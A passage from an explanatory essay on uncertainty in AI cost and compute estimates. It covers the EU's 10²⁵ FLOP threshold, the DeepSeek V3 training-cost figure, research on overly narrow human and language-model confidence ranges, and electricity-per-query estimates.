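Who uses the chips is much less certain than how many there are, so usage is the better input to refine. Epoch AI assumes that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's computing power. If it used three-quarters, the five developers' total would rise by about 6 percentage points. Counting chips more accurately would help little, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents for Google's stock of TPUs, an error factor of only about 1.2.

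The installation time matters about as much. A delay of six months instead of three raises the share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by 7 percentage points. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and "within weeks" later that year, which favours the lower share. But chip makers may record a sale before the cloud company receives the hardware, which would lengthen the delay.

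Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from how "user" is defined. When Microsoft runs an OpenAI model for its own customers, either company could count as the user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts the effect of this choice at 10% to 25% of a developer's estimate. More research can't remove this uncertainty, so anyone who needs the figure first has to decide which definition fits their question.

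Epoch AI's later *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* gives medians and 90% ranges from Monte Carlo models, which a reader can use directly in the threshold check.

### The EU's training threshold

Rough estimates are least useful near a legal threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

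The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask developers for an estimate that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. The Commission doesn't attach a probability to this margin. The last column of the table shows it as an error factor of 1.3.

| Estimated FLOP | Range allowed by a 30% margin | Chance of being on the wrong side of 10²⁵ |
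|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 to 6.5 × 10²⁴ | under 0.01% |
| 8 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵ | 8% |
| 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 37% |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 8.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 13% |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 to 2.6 × 10²⁵ | under 0.01% |

An estimate that meets the Commission's standard can leave the answer open if it falls between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but settles it otherwise.

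The Commission accepts any method and describes two. A developer can multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their theoretical speed and their utilisation, or it can multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. In one example of the first method, the Commission assumes 50% utilisation. If the true figure were 35%, that error alone would use up the whole margin. The Commission offers the second method only for some models that use all their parameters for every token. Using it with the total parameters of a model with DeepSeek V3's proportions would overstate the compute 18-fold.

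The rules on which compute to include can matter more than the measurements. If a developer trains on artificial data that isn't publicly accessible, it must count the compute used to generate that data, including the samples it threw away. Suppose a model of the same size writes ten samples for each one the developer keeps. Per parameter, training takes 6 FLOP for each token and generation takes 2, so each kept token takes 26 FLOP in total. If a tenth of the training text is made this way, total compute rises by a third, which is more than the whole margin. A developer need not count failed experiments, safety evaluations, or the training of a larger model whose outputs it uses to teach a smaller one.

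Developers should estimate a model's training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is over the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is under, they must keep track of their compute in case the model crosses the threshold later. The obligations apply as soon as it does, even if the developer hasn't noticed. A developer that thinks overlooking a crossing would cost 20 times as much as preparing needlessly should start preparing when the chance of crossing reaches 5%, which corresponds to an estimate of about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

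A small error in a compute estimate near the 10²⁵ threshold mostly affects who has to prove what, because crossing the threshold does not fully settle a model's status. A developer may argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission will consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold. But the developer has to supply the evidence, and the obligations continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

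Outsiders' estimates of training compute have errors far larger than 30%, but they can still be good enough for models far from a legal threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who wrote the LessWrong post on very large models, guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the initial training of its Opus 4 models. With an error factor of 4, the chance that the models fall below the EU's threshold is less than 0.01%, and the chance that they fall below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's SB 53 is 10%.

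On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Nesov took this to include some Opus models, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8. Nesov lowered the guess for active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion, and for training tokens per active parameter from 120 to 60. Under the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, these changes lower the estimate of training compute from 3.0 × 10²⁶ to about 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

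If the new guess is right, the old one was about four times too high. The error made no difference for the EU's threshold, since both figures are well above it, but it wrongly put the models above California's.

A more exact compute estimate can help show whether a model is over 10²⁵ FLOP, but not whether it is dangerous. IT之家 reports that McCandlish considers compute a poorer guide to progress than outsiders expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶ for large developers.

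In Europe, by contrast, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and it listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But in April it had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the current threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). For a developer planning next year's model, a tenfold change in the threshold is a bigger risk than a 30% error in its own estimate.

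### Turning an error into time

When a quantity grows or shrinks at a steady rate, an error in its level is equivalent to a delay. If it changes by a factor g each year, an error of a factor F corresponds to

years = ln F ÷ ln g

Suppose a start-up underestimates its serving cost by a factor of 3. If costs fall tenfold a year, it reaches its planned cost about six months late. If they fall by a factor of 1.4 a year, it waits more than three years and may run out of money first.

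| Change per year | Error of 30% | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.4 months | 6 months | 1 year |
| 4-fold | 2.3 months | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 2.6-fold | 3.3 months | 14 months | 2.4 years |
| 1.4-fold | 9 months | 3.3 years | 6.8 years |
| 1.3-fold | 1 year | 4.2 years | 8.8 years |

Which row applies depends on the quantity being estimated. According to Epoch AI, AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the bottom row applies when the savings come only from better hardware. The total cost of an AI task can fall much faster because programmers also improve the software and developers find smaller models that do the same work.

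Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows four to five times a year. At that pace, the 30% margin in the EU's guidelines equals about two months of growth. A developer that keeps up with the trend and stays just below the threshold with one model will almost certainly cross it with the next. Whether the first estimate was 20% too low may matter legally, but it hardly affects how soon the developer falls under the rules.

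OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep growing faster than the chip industry forever, because their share of the world's compute can't exceed 100%. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that they quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year, and a starting share of 20% would reach about 80% within five years. If the true starting share is 15%, they would get there a year later. An error that size doesn't change the conclusion that their growth will have to slow within several years, though it would matter to someone betting on the exact year.

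The claim that the five developers use less than half of the total goes out of date much sooner. If their combined share also grew by a third a year, it would rise from 42% to 50% in just over seven months. Google's and Meta's labs may well have grown more slowly, but there are signs that the combined share is nearing 50%. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). OpenAI's is growing threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, while the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If computing power grew in line with spending, the two companies gained about 5 percentage points in a year, more than half of the 8-point margin. By December 2026, an estimate for the end of 2025 is no longer good enough to show whether the five developers use less than half.

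Converting an error into time works only while the trend continues. (An error in the growth rate is harder to correct, because it compounds.) In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year. A start-up that had underestimated its costs and was waiting for cheaper chips would have ended up further from its target than when it started waiting.

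## False precision and overconfident error bars

The threshold check is only as reliable as its error factor. If a cost estimate is $2 with an error factor of 2, the true cost has a 0.5% chance of being above $6. If the error factor should have been 10, the chance is 22%.

False precision means stating a figure or range more exactly than the evidence supports. The simplest form is giving too many digits. A range can also be too narrow because its author is overconfident or because it covers only one source of uncertainty. For example, the LessWrong post's margin of 83% to 84% reflected only doubt about stored input. People may also repeat a carefully qualified figure without its qualifications. The reported cost of training DeepSeek V3 combines most of these problems.

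### What DeepSeek counted

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company put the cost of training the model at $5.576 million.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer contexts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek could take the chip-hours from its own records, but it assumed the hourly rental price. The rent is also hypothetical, because the company trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 chips. The total would be $4.2 million at $1.50 an hour and $8.4 million at $3, so the last three digits of $5.576 million add no information about the dollar cost.

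DeepSeek's figure of 2.8 million chip-hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million from general formulas. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million is only about half of DeepSeek's, mainly because it assumes a much lower price per chip-hour. The usual rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. To do that in 2.664 million hours, each chip had to sustain about a third of its rated 16-bit speed, which is ordinary for a training run.

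DeepSeek also said the figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one part of a design to see whether it mattered.) S&P Global adds that the figure excludes the cost of talent. The table also has no line for developing the R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek trained V3 to reproduce. The post-training line covers only $10,000 of chip time.

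### How people read it

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and a week later Nvidia's shares fell almost 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion of its market value. Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that DeepSeek had triggered the panic with models that seemed to rival the best American ones at a fraction of the training cost. NBC New York put the combined loss of Nvidia and the chipmaker Broadcom at $800 billion and repeated DeepSeek's caveat.

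The reported cost of DeepSeek's V3 may not have caused much of the fall in Nvidia's stock. Understanding AI's *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock* points out that DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips, and that investors had already had a week to react to R1. They had known V3's cost for about a month.

The $6 million figure was roughly right for DeepSeek's final training run but wrong for almost everything people used it for. Headlines gave it as the total cost of the model, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote an essay denying that DeepSeek could "do for $6M what cost US AI companies billions". Some sceptics instead doubted that the figure was honest. One strategist told Fortune (2025) that he didn't believe DeepSeek could have built its model with H800s, and that he put little trust in what Chinese companies say. This objection was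 misplaced because the arithmetic supports the chip-hours.

The corrections then went too far the other way. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. Wccftech's *AI markets were deceived to believe in DeepSeek low training costs* called this about four hundred times what the markets had believed. TweakTown's *DeepSeek misled the AI market* put training costs "in the billions not millions" and attributed the original figure to R1 instead of V3.

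But DeepSeek shares these servers with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and the servers are also used for trading, research and customer service. SemiAnalysis counts about 20,000 H800s and H100s among them. Those chips provide 175 million chip-hours a year, and V3's training used 1.6% of that. Attributing the whole fleet's cost to one model is as misleading as attributing the model's whole development cost to one run. The $944 million figure is also given to three significant digits, although it is an outsider's estimate for a private company.

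### An exact answer to the wrong question

Suppose a government wants to estimate the compute cost of developing a model like V3 from scratch. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of research and development compute at three other companies. If V3's run took a similar share, the total cost was between $25 million and $58 million. That range reflects only the differences among three companies, so a fairer estimate would be about $40 million with an error factor of 3, or $13 million to $120 million, before salaries.

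For this question, $5.576 million is about seven times too low, though it looks much better than a range as vague as "$13 million to $120 million". Readers can't see the error from the exact figure, but anyone who sees the range knows that the budget needs more work. The exact figure is better only for a narrower question, such as what it would cost to repeat DeepSeek's run with a finished recipe.

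The exact figure also reaches governments. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide written for them, has a table of training efforts that lists $5.576 million for V3 next to the chip-hours, but omits the assumed price per chip-hour. The academic review *LLMs4All* (2025) compares $5.6 million with $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4. TweakTown gives $100 million to $200 million for GPT-4, so the two ranges share only the $100 million figure. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 more than two years before V3, when the same performance cost more to reach.

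Repeating a number can also introduce errors into it. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), which tests AI systems that check facts, includes the claim that V3 took "2,788M" chip-hours and cost $5.6 million. An AI checker noticed that the hours were a thousand times too high, but wrongly added that the dollar figure was a community estimate that DeepSeek had never reported. The final review still marked the checker's verdict as correct. Anyone could have caught the error in the hours without the source, because 2.8 billion hours at $2 each would cost $5.6 billion.

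### How narrow people's ranges are

DeepSeek gave no range. Most people who give one make it too narrow, and psychologists have been measuring this error since the 1960s.

*A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 2013), first circulated as a draft in 1969, describes the classic experiment. Harvard students, most of them at the business school and all with some training in decision analysis, estimated quantities such as American egg production in 1965. *Overconfidence in Estimation* (Block and Harper, 1991) reports that only about 33% of their 50% ranges contained the true value. Their wider ranges were even less well calibrated. In one group, 46% of the answers fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. In another group, the ranges should have missed a tenth as many, 0.2%, but still missed 40%.

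Alpert and Raiffa then showed later groups their results and begged them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", meaning to move the ends of their ranges further apart. The share of 50% ranges that contained the true value rose to 43%. In two of these groups, the share of true values outside the 98% ranges fell from 39% to 23%, still more than ten times the expected 2%.

Psychologists now call this overprecision. Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, summarize several studies in which people's 90% ranges contained the right answer less than half the time. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2004), Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. The degree of overconfidence depends on how the question is asked. People were much less overconfident when they chose between two answers. In one experiment, 80% ranges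 contained the right answer 39% of the time when people gave the range as a whole, and 57% when they estimated the two ends separately.

Experts' ranges can miss the truth about as often as novices' do. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked IT professionals and students in San Diego for ranges on questions about the IT industry and the students' university. On their own subject, people gave ranges that were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

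*Managerial Miscalibration*, by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, tested 80% ranges outside the laboratory, using more than 13,300 forecasts of the next year's stock market return collected between 2001 and 2011, mostly from chief financial officers. The ranges contained the actual return 36% of the time, and only 59% even in the calmest quarters. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, whereas the middle 80% of historical returns spanned 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave a range that wide. The forecasts share the same few dozen market outcomes, so they are far from 13,300 independent tests. *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, by Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), followed individual executives and found that they widened their ranges after a miss, but not enough.

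People seem to realise when they know little, but they don't widen their ranges enough to reflect it. Block and Harper asked 100 students for ranges with a 50% chance of containing the true value. For familiar things, such as the height of a drink can, 49% of the ranges contained it. For unfamiliar ones, such as the area of Singapore, only 29% did. The students gave wider ranges for the unfamiliar items, making the top 3.6 times the bottom, but the middles of those ranges were off by a factor of 6.5 on average. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an odder result by Teigen and Jørgensen, whose participants gave 90% ranges but, when asked, expected only about half of them to be right.

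Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, offer an explanation for overly narrow error bars. They asked people how quantities such as commuting times are distributed in a city. The answers had about the same spread as the real quantities, but people hadn't widened them to account for their own ignorance of the city. An analyst of AI costs can make the same mistake by using the lowest and highest advertised rental prices of a chip as the range. This range captures how much advertised prices differ, but not the chance that the company pays a price nobody advertises.

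Weather forecasters are the exception. In two experiments, they gave ranges for the next day's high temperature that should have missed the actual high 25% of the time, and the ranges missed 27% of the time in one experiment and 21% in the other. Forecasters make this kind of estimate every day and learn the answer a day later, whereas analysts of AI costs may wait years before a prospectus lets them check theirs.

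### Correcting a stated error factor

These hit rates imply a correction. If errors are lognormal, a 90% range should extend 1.645σ either side of the estimate on a log scale. A range that contains the true value only half the time extends 0.674σ, or 41% as far, which is close to the 40% in Soll and Klayman's work. Correcting it means multiplying the logarithm of the error factor by 2.44, which is the same as raising the factor to the power 2.44.

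| How often the "90%" ranges hold the truth | Stated factor 1.5 becomes | Stated factor 2 becomes | Stated factor 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 65% | 2.0 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 5.4 | 15 |

The error factors assigned to the inputs of Pope's overtraining estimate are judgements of this kind. Together they gave a combined error factor of about 10 and a 0.05% chance that companies don't exceed the Chinchilla recommendation at all. If those judgements are as overconfident as the typical participant's, the combined factor is about 275 and the chance rises to 9%. The conclusion that companies exceed the recommendation still probably holds, and Meta's published training data supports it independently.

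The full correction should apply only to inputs that somebody guessed, though. Published chip speeds don't come from memory, and Block and Harper's students were well calibrated on familiar things.

### Ranges from language models

People increasingly ask language models for estimates like these, and the models' ranges are also too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested several models on 500 Fermi questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with answers given in powers of ten. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the correct answer about 65% of the time.

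GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the correct answer 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90% confidence, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%. As at Harvard, asking for more certainty hardly changed the result. Epstein and colleagues hypothesize that each of a model's attempts covers only a slice of the possibilities and misses the tails, which would explain the plateau.

These were small models, now well out of date. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 larger models on 1,000 questions about quantities in the news that were settled between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search about 320,000 older articles before answering. None reached the 90% target. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, and DeepSeek V3.2 was last at 61.5%. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, so the current generation may have narrowed the gap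 further.

Most models' ranges contained the true value more than 80% of the time for answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time for answers above 100,000, with several models below 50%. Nearly every quantity in AI economics exceeds 100,000 when written out in dollars, tokens or FLOP, although it isn't clear whether the models do worse because the numbers are large or because of the subjects in which large numbers arise.

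*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found much worse results on its tasks, where 95% ranges contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time. More reasoning effort widened the ranges but did not improve calibration. In QuantSightBench, however, more effort usually helped a little, with Claude Opus 4.5 rising from 65% at low effort to 73% at high. Picking the most accurate model is not a safe solution either, since that model was not the best calibrated in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well 15 models judge their own answers.

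Conformal prediction, a statistical correction, works better than asking a model to think more. The researcher collects the model's ranges for questions with known answers and measures how far outside its range each true value fell. For 99% ranges, the researcher then finds the distance that would have covered 99% of those cases and widens every new range by that much at both ends. This brought Epstein and colleagues' models close to the target. But the method works only if the new questions resemble the ones with known answers, and companies have disclosed too few true costs to build a good set of such questions for AI economics.

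### Whether exact numbers persuade

False precision matters because readers respond to it. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer found in *Show Me the Numbers* (2014) that people take a more exact estimate as a sign that its author is more confident. Mason and colleagues found in 2013 that counteroffers in negotiations are closer to an exact opening price than to a round one, because the other side assumes that whoever named the exact price knows more about the value.

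The effect has limits. Loschelder and colleagues reported in 2016 that very exact prices backfire with experts, who wonder what could justify the last digits. An engineer who has rented chips might well dismiss $5.576 million as too exact, but most people who saw the figure had never rented chips.

Admitting uncertainty reduces readers' trust less than analysts often fear. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, using facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some readers saw only a number, while others also saw a numerical range or a verbal warning that the true value could be higher or lower. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly after the verbal warnings.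 So an analyst loses very little trust by writing "$4 million to $8 million", and probably less than by writing "about $6 million, though this is uncertain".

### Manski's case against certitude

The economist Charles Manski has made the broadest case against false precision, in his 2011 article *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* and in later work. He uses "incredible" to mean "not believable". He argues that analysts give governments exact predictions based on assumptions nobody has good reason to accept.

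Conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. Data alone usually support only a wide range. Each added assumption narrows it, and a strong enough set reduces it to a single number. That number's precision comes mostly from the assumptions, even though it looks like the most informative result. Manski recommends starting with the range that the weakest assumptions allow, then showing how much each further assumption narrows it, so that readers can use the narrowest range whose assumptions they accept.

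One of Manski's main examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed laws for the US Congress. In March 2010 it estimated, without giving a range, that the health care reform would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The figure was a small difference between much larger costs and savings, and it depended on how millions of people, employers and insurers would respond. Manski calls such numbers conventional certitudes, because people generally treat them as accurate whether or not they are.

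Defenders of single numbers reply that Congress needs one official figure for its budget rules, and that politicians would pick whichever end of a range suits them. These arguments have some force where a rule needs one number, as the EU's training threshold does. But they don't justify hiding the range from people making a decision, who can't tell from a single number whether another plausible value would change their choice.

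Manski's approach can be applied to DeepSeek's figure by separating the assumptions behind it. The chip-hour count requires almost none. Converting it to dollars requires assuming a rental price, and treating the result as the cost of developing V3 requires assuming that earlier research was free, which DeepSeek explicitly did not do.

### Ranges too wide to be wrong

Analysts can overcorrect for overconfidence by giving ranges too wide to be useful, such as a cost of between a hundredth of a cent and $1,000 per million tokens. That range will almost certainly contain the true cost, but Qin and Andriushchenko note that a range from minus infinity to infinity also has a perfect hit rate.

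They therefore score ranges with a rule that the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972. On a logarithmic scale, for a 90% range, it is

score = ln(upper end ÷ lower end) + 20 × the logarithmic distance by which the truth falls outside

Lower scores are better. The 20 is 2 divided by the 10% chance of a miss, and with this value forecasters get the best average score by reporting the range they really believe. The table shows the scores for four possible ranges for DeepSeek's cost of 30 cents per million output tokens.

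| 90% range | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 cents | 0.5 | 35.8 | 36.3 |
| 20 to 45 cents | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 cents to $2.20 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 0.01 cents to $1,000 | 16.1 | 0 | 16.1 |

Any outsider could have worked out the third range, from the compute floor to the list price, before DeepSeek's disclosure. It scores far better than either a narrow range around the floor or the range that excludes nothing.

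*The case for overconfidence is overstated* argues that people give narrow ranges because they reasonably trade accuracy for information. A dinner guest who says "5:30ish" is more helpful than one who says "between 5 and 8", even if the second is more often right. This explains conversation well, but as a commenter there replied, people could still give a wider range when someone specifically asks for a 90% range. An analyst can give a 50% range for planning and a 90% range for the risks.

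### The dispute over made-up numbers

Some inputs have no data behind them, and people disagree about whether to put numbers on them. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended doing so in a 2013 post, *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*. He argued that people who rely on intuition also make up their judgements and then combine them badly, while made-up numbers at least let them follow the rules of probability.

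Suppose a rumour claims that a company has secretly trained a model ten times larger than its last. An analyst guesses that 5% of companies have done so at any given time, and that such a rumour appears in 80% of the true cases and 20% of the others. The chance that the rumour is true is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.19), or 17%. Someone relying on intuition may focus on the 80% and forget how rare such models are. If the share of companies is actually 10% rather than 5%, the chance is 31%, still much nearer to 17% than to 80%.

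LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for more restraint in a 2008 post, *When (Not) To Use Probabilities*. He accepts that putting a number on a feeling can expose contradictions. But he argues that people's instincts evolved to work without numbers, and that turning a feeling into an invented probability, calculating with it and acting on the result can do more harm than good. His rule is that "numbers should come from numbers". One of his examples is the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would destroy the world. Anyone who calls this a one-in-a-million chance implies that they could make a million equally reliable statements and be wrong only about one time, which nobody can do.

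Alexander and Yudkowsky disagree less than their titles suggest. Alexander is right when people can judge the parts of an estimate but combine them badly, and Yudkowsky is right when the parts are no better than the gut feeling they came from. MacGregor and Armstrong's experiments include both cases. Splitting a question into parts improved estimates of the world wheat harvest but worsened estimates of Argentine immigration. Most AI cost estimates mix inputs based on numbers, such as a chip's speed, with guesses, such as Pope's 500 million tokens per second. Analysts should mark which inputs are guesses.

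The charity evaluator GiveWell takes a third position, making rough estimates without fully believing them. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky set out the argument in 2011 in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*. Anyone who compares many options by rough estimates and picks those with the highest will tend to choose options whose estimates are too high. The remedy is to start from a prior, which is what one would expect of such an option before seeing the estimate, and move towards the estimate only as far as its reliability justifies.

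That year, GiveWell examined a published estimate that treating children for intestinal worms cost $3.41 per year of healthy life gained. Although the estimate was given to the cent, GiveWell found spreadsheet errors that had made the treatment look about a hundred times too cheap.

If the prior and the estimate are both lognormal, the adjustment is a weighted average of their logarithms. The weight on the estimate is

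w = (ln F of the prior)² ÷ [(ln F of the prior)² + (ln F of the estimate)²]

Suppose a company is choosing between two software techniques for cutting its serving costs. By a rough calculation, the first would cut costs by a factor of 100, with an error factor of 10. In tests, the second cut costs by a factor of 5, with an error factor of 1.5. Past techniques have typically cut costs by a factor of 1.5, with an error factor of 3.

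| Technique | Estimated saving | Error factor | Weight on the estimate | Saving after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough calculation | 100-fold | 10 | 19% | 3.3-fold |
| Tested | 5-fold | 1.5 | 88% | 4.3-fold |

The tested technique ranks higher, although its headline figure is 20 times smaller. If better evidence reduced the first technique's error factor to 2 without changing its hundredfold estimate, its discounted saving would be 30-fold and it would rank higher instead.

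The weak point is the prior, which is itself a rough estimate. A bell curve also treats extreme results as nearly impossible, though they sometimes happen. The hundredfold speed-up of AMD's chip, for example, is over six standard deviations from this prior. An analyst whose prior allows for occasional huge gains will discount the first technique less. Discounting also shouldn't become an excuse for ignoring surprising estimates, and analysts should first check the ones that are easy to check.

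### Good practice

The way an analyst sets a range measurably affects how often it contains the true value. In one method, the analyst gives a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, and only then states their confidence in the range. Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence* cites a study in which experts using this method gave 80% ranges that were right 68% of the time, much better than usual. Haran proposes dividing the whole span of possible values into intervals and giving each a probability, which forces people to consider values they would otherwise forget. In Haran's tests, this reduced overprecision and sometimes eliminated it.

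Past data help only if people use them. In one early experiment, 31 people forecast 14 quantities with the historical figures in front of them, and 42% of the true values fell outside their 98% ranges. Ranges from the historical minimum to the historical maximum would have contained the true values for 11 of the 14 quantities. An analyst can do something similar by comparing old estimates with later disclosures and widening new ranges by the size of past misses. The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), doubts that any mathematical correction will work consistently on people, so the record of misses needs regular updating.

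Wording can make a figure harder to misuse when other people repeat it. "Rent for V3's final training run, about $6 million" is safer than "training cost, $5.576 million" because its limits are in the label rather than in a later sentence. A range should come with its confidence level and a note of what it leaves out.

Epoch AI's database of AI models records training compute, parameter counts and amounts of training data. Epoch gives its estimates one of three main confidence labels, each corresponding to a 90% range that can be expressed as an error factor. The last column shows the threshold check for a model with an estimated 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute.

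| Label | Error factor | Chance that the model is really below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 5% |
| Likely | 10 | 22% |
| Speculative | 30 | 30% |

Even "Confident" allows a ninefold range from bottom to top, wider than most readers would guess from the word. The label describes the least certain of the three quantities, so a model with a published parameter count can still have a poor label because the amount of text used to train it is unknown. Anyone who copies a figure from the database should also copy the label's error factor, because the figure looks the same whichever of the three labels it has.

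## When the formula is wrong or the assumptions are out of date

An error factor shows how far off an answer may be, assuming the formula is right. An input error is a wrong value in a sound formula, such as a rental price of $2 an hour when the company pays $4. A structural error means the formula itself omits or misdescribes something important. Analysts who suspect a problem often widen the ranges on their inputs, but this helps only with input errors.

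The compute floor for DeepSeek V3 shows why. Its inputs are mostly published, so an error factor of 1.5 would be reasonable, which gives 2.7 to 6 cents per million output tokens. DeepSeek's cost was 30 cents. An analyst could stretch the range to include it by raising the error factor to 7.3, but the range would then also reach down to half a cent, which is less than those chips could achieve at that rent. The stretched range would still fail for long conversations, because context length doesn't appear in the formula. Monte Carlo simulation doesn't solve this, since all its thousands of draws go through the same formula. (The 38-fold disagreement over cache size was mostly structural too.)

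A 2026 forum analysis of AI's future electricity use keeps the two problems apart. It starts from the amount of human work that AI might do:

electricity = workdays × tokens per workday × price per token × share of the price spent on serving × electricity's share of that ÷ electricity price

The central values are about 12 million tokens per eight-hour workday, $1.40 per million tokens, 60%, 12% and 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. With these values, one workday takes about 20 kilowatt-hours. AI doing the work of a billion people, 250 days a year, would use about 5 trillion kilowatt-hours, or 15% of the world's current electricity.

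The analyst gives every input a probability range and warns separately that the framing may be wrong. Data on real agents led the analyst to cut the tokens per workday from 140 million to around 10 million and the price from $5 to around $1. Together these changes shrink the estimate 70-fold. Better data can't fix the framing in the same way. AI work may not divide into human workdays, and prices may not track electricity use. If a company halves its prices by accepting a lower profit, the estimated electricity use also halves unless the analyst raises the share spent on serving.

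### Electricity per chatbot query

Outsiders have been estimating how much electricity a chatbot query uses since 2023, and Google has now measured it for its own service. The usual unit is the watt-hour (Wh). A 10-watt LED bulb uses 0.3 Wh in just under two minutes.

The best-known early figure, about 3 Wh per request, comes from *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023). Alphabet's chairman had said that an exchange with a language model would probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search, and Google had put a search at 0.3 Wh, which together give 3 Wh. SemiAnalysis had estimated that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers. At 6.5 kilowatts each, they would use 564,000 kilowatt-hours a day, or 2.9 Wh for each of 195 million requests. Researchers had also measured 3.96 Wh per request for BLOOM, an open model.

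Each of the three figures has a weakness, although they seem to confirm one another. The chairman was talking about cost, not electricity, and Google's search figure dated from 2009. BLOOM ran on a research cluster with few requests and no batching. SemiAnalysis assumed a typical answer had 2,000 tokens, or 1,500 words.

In February 2025, Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* reworked the estimate for GPT-4o:

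- **Arithmetic.** An answer of 500 tokens, at two FLOP for each of 100 billion active parameters, takes 10¹⁴ FLOP.
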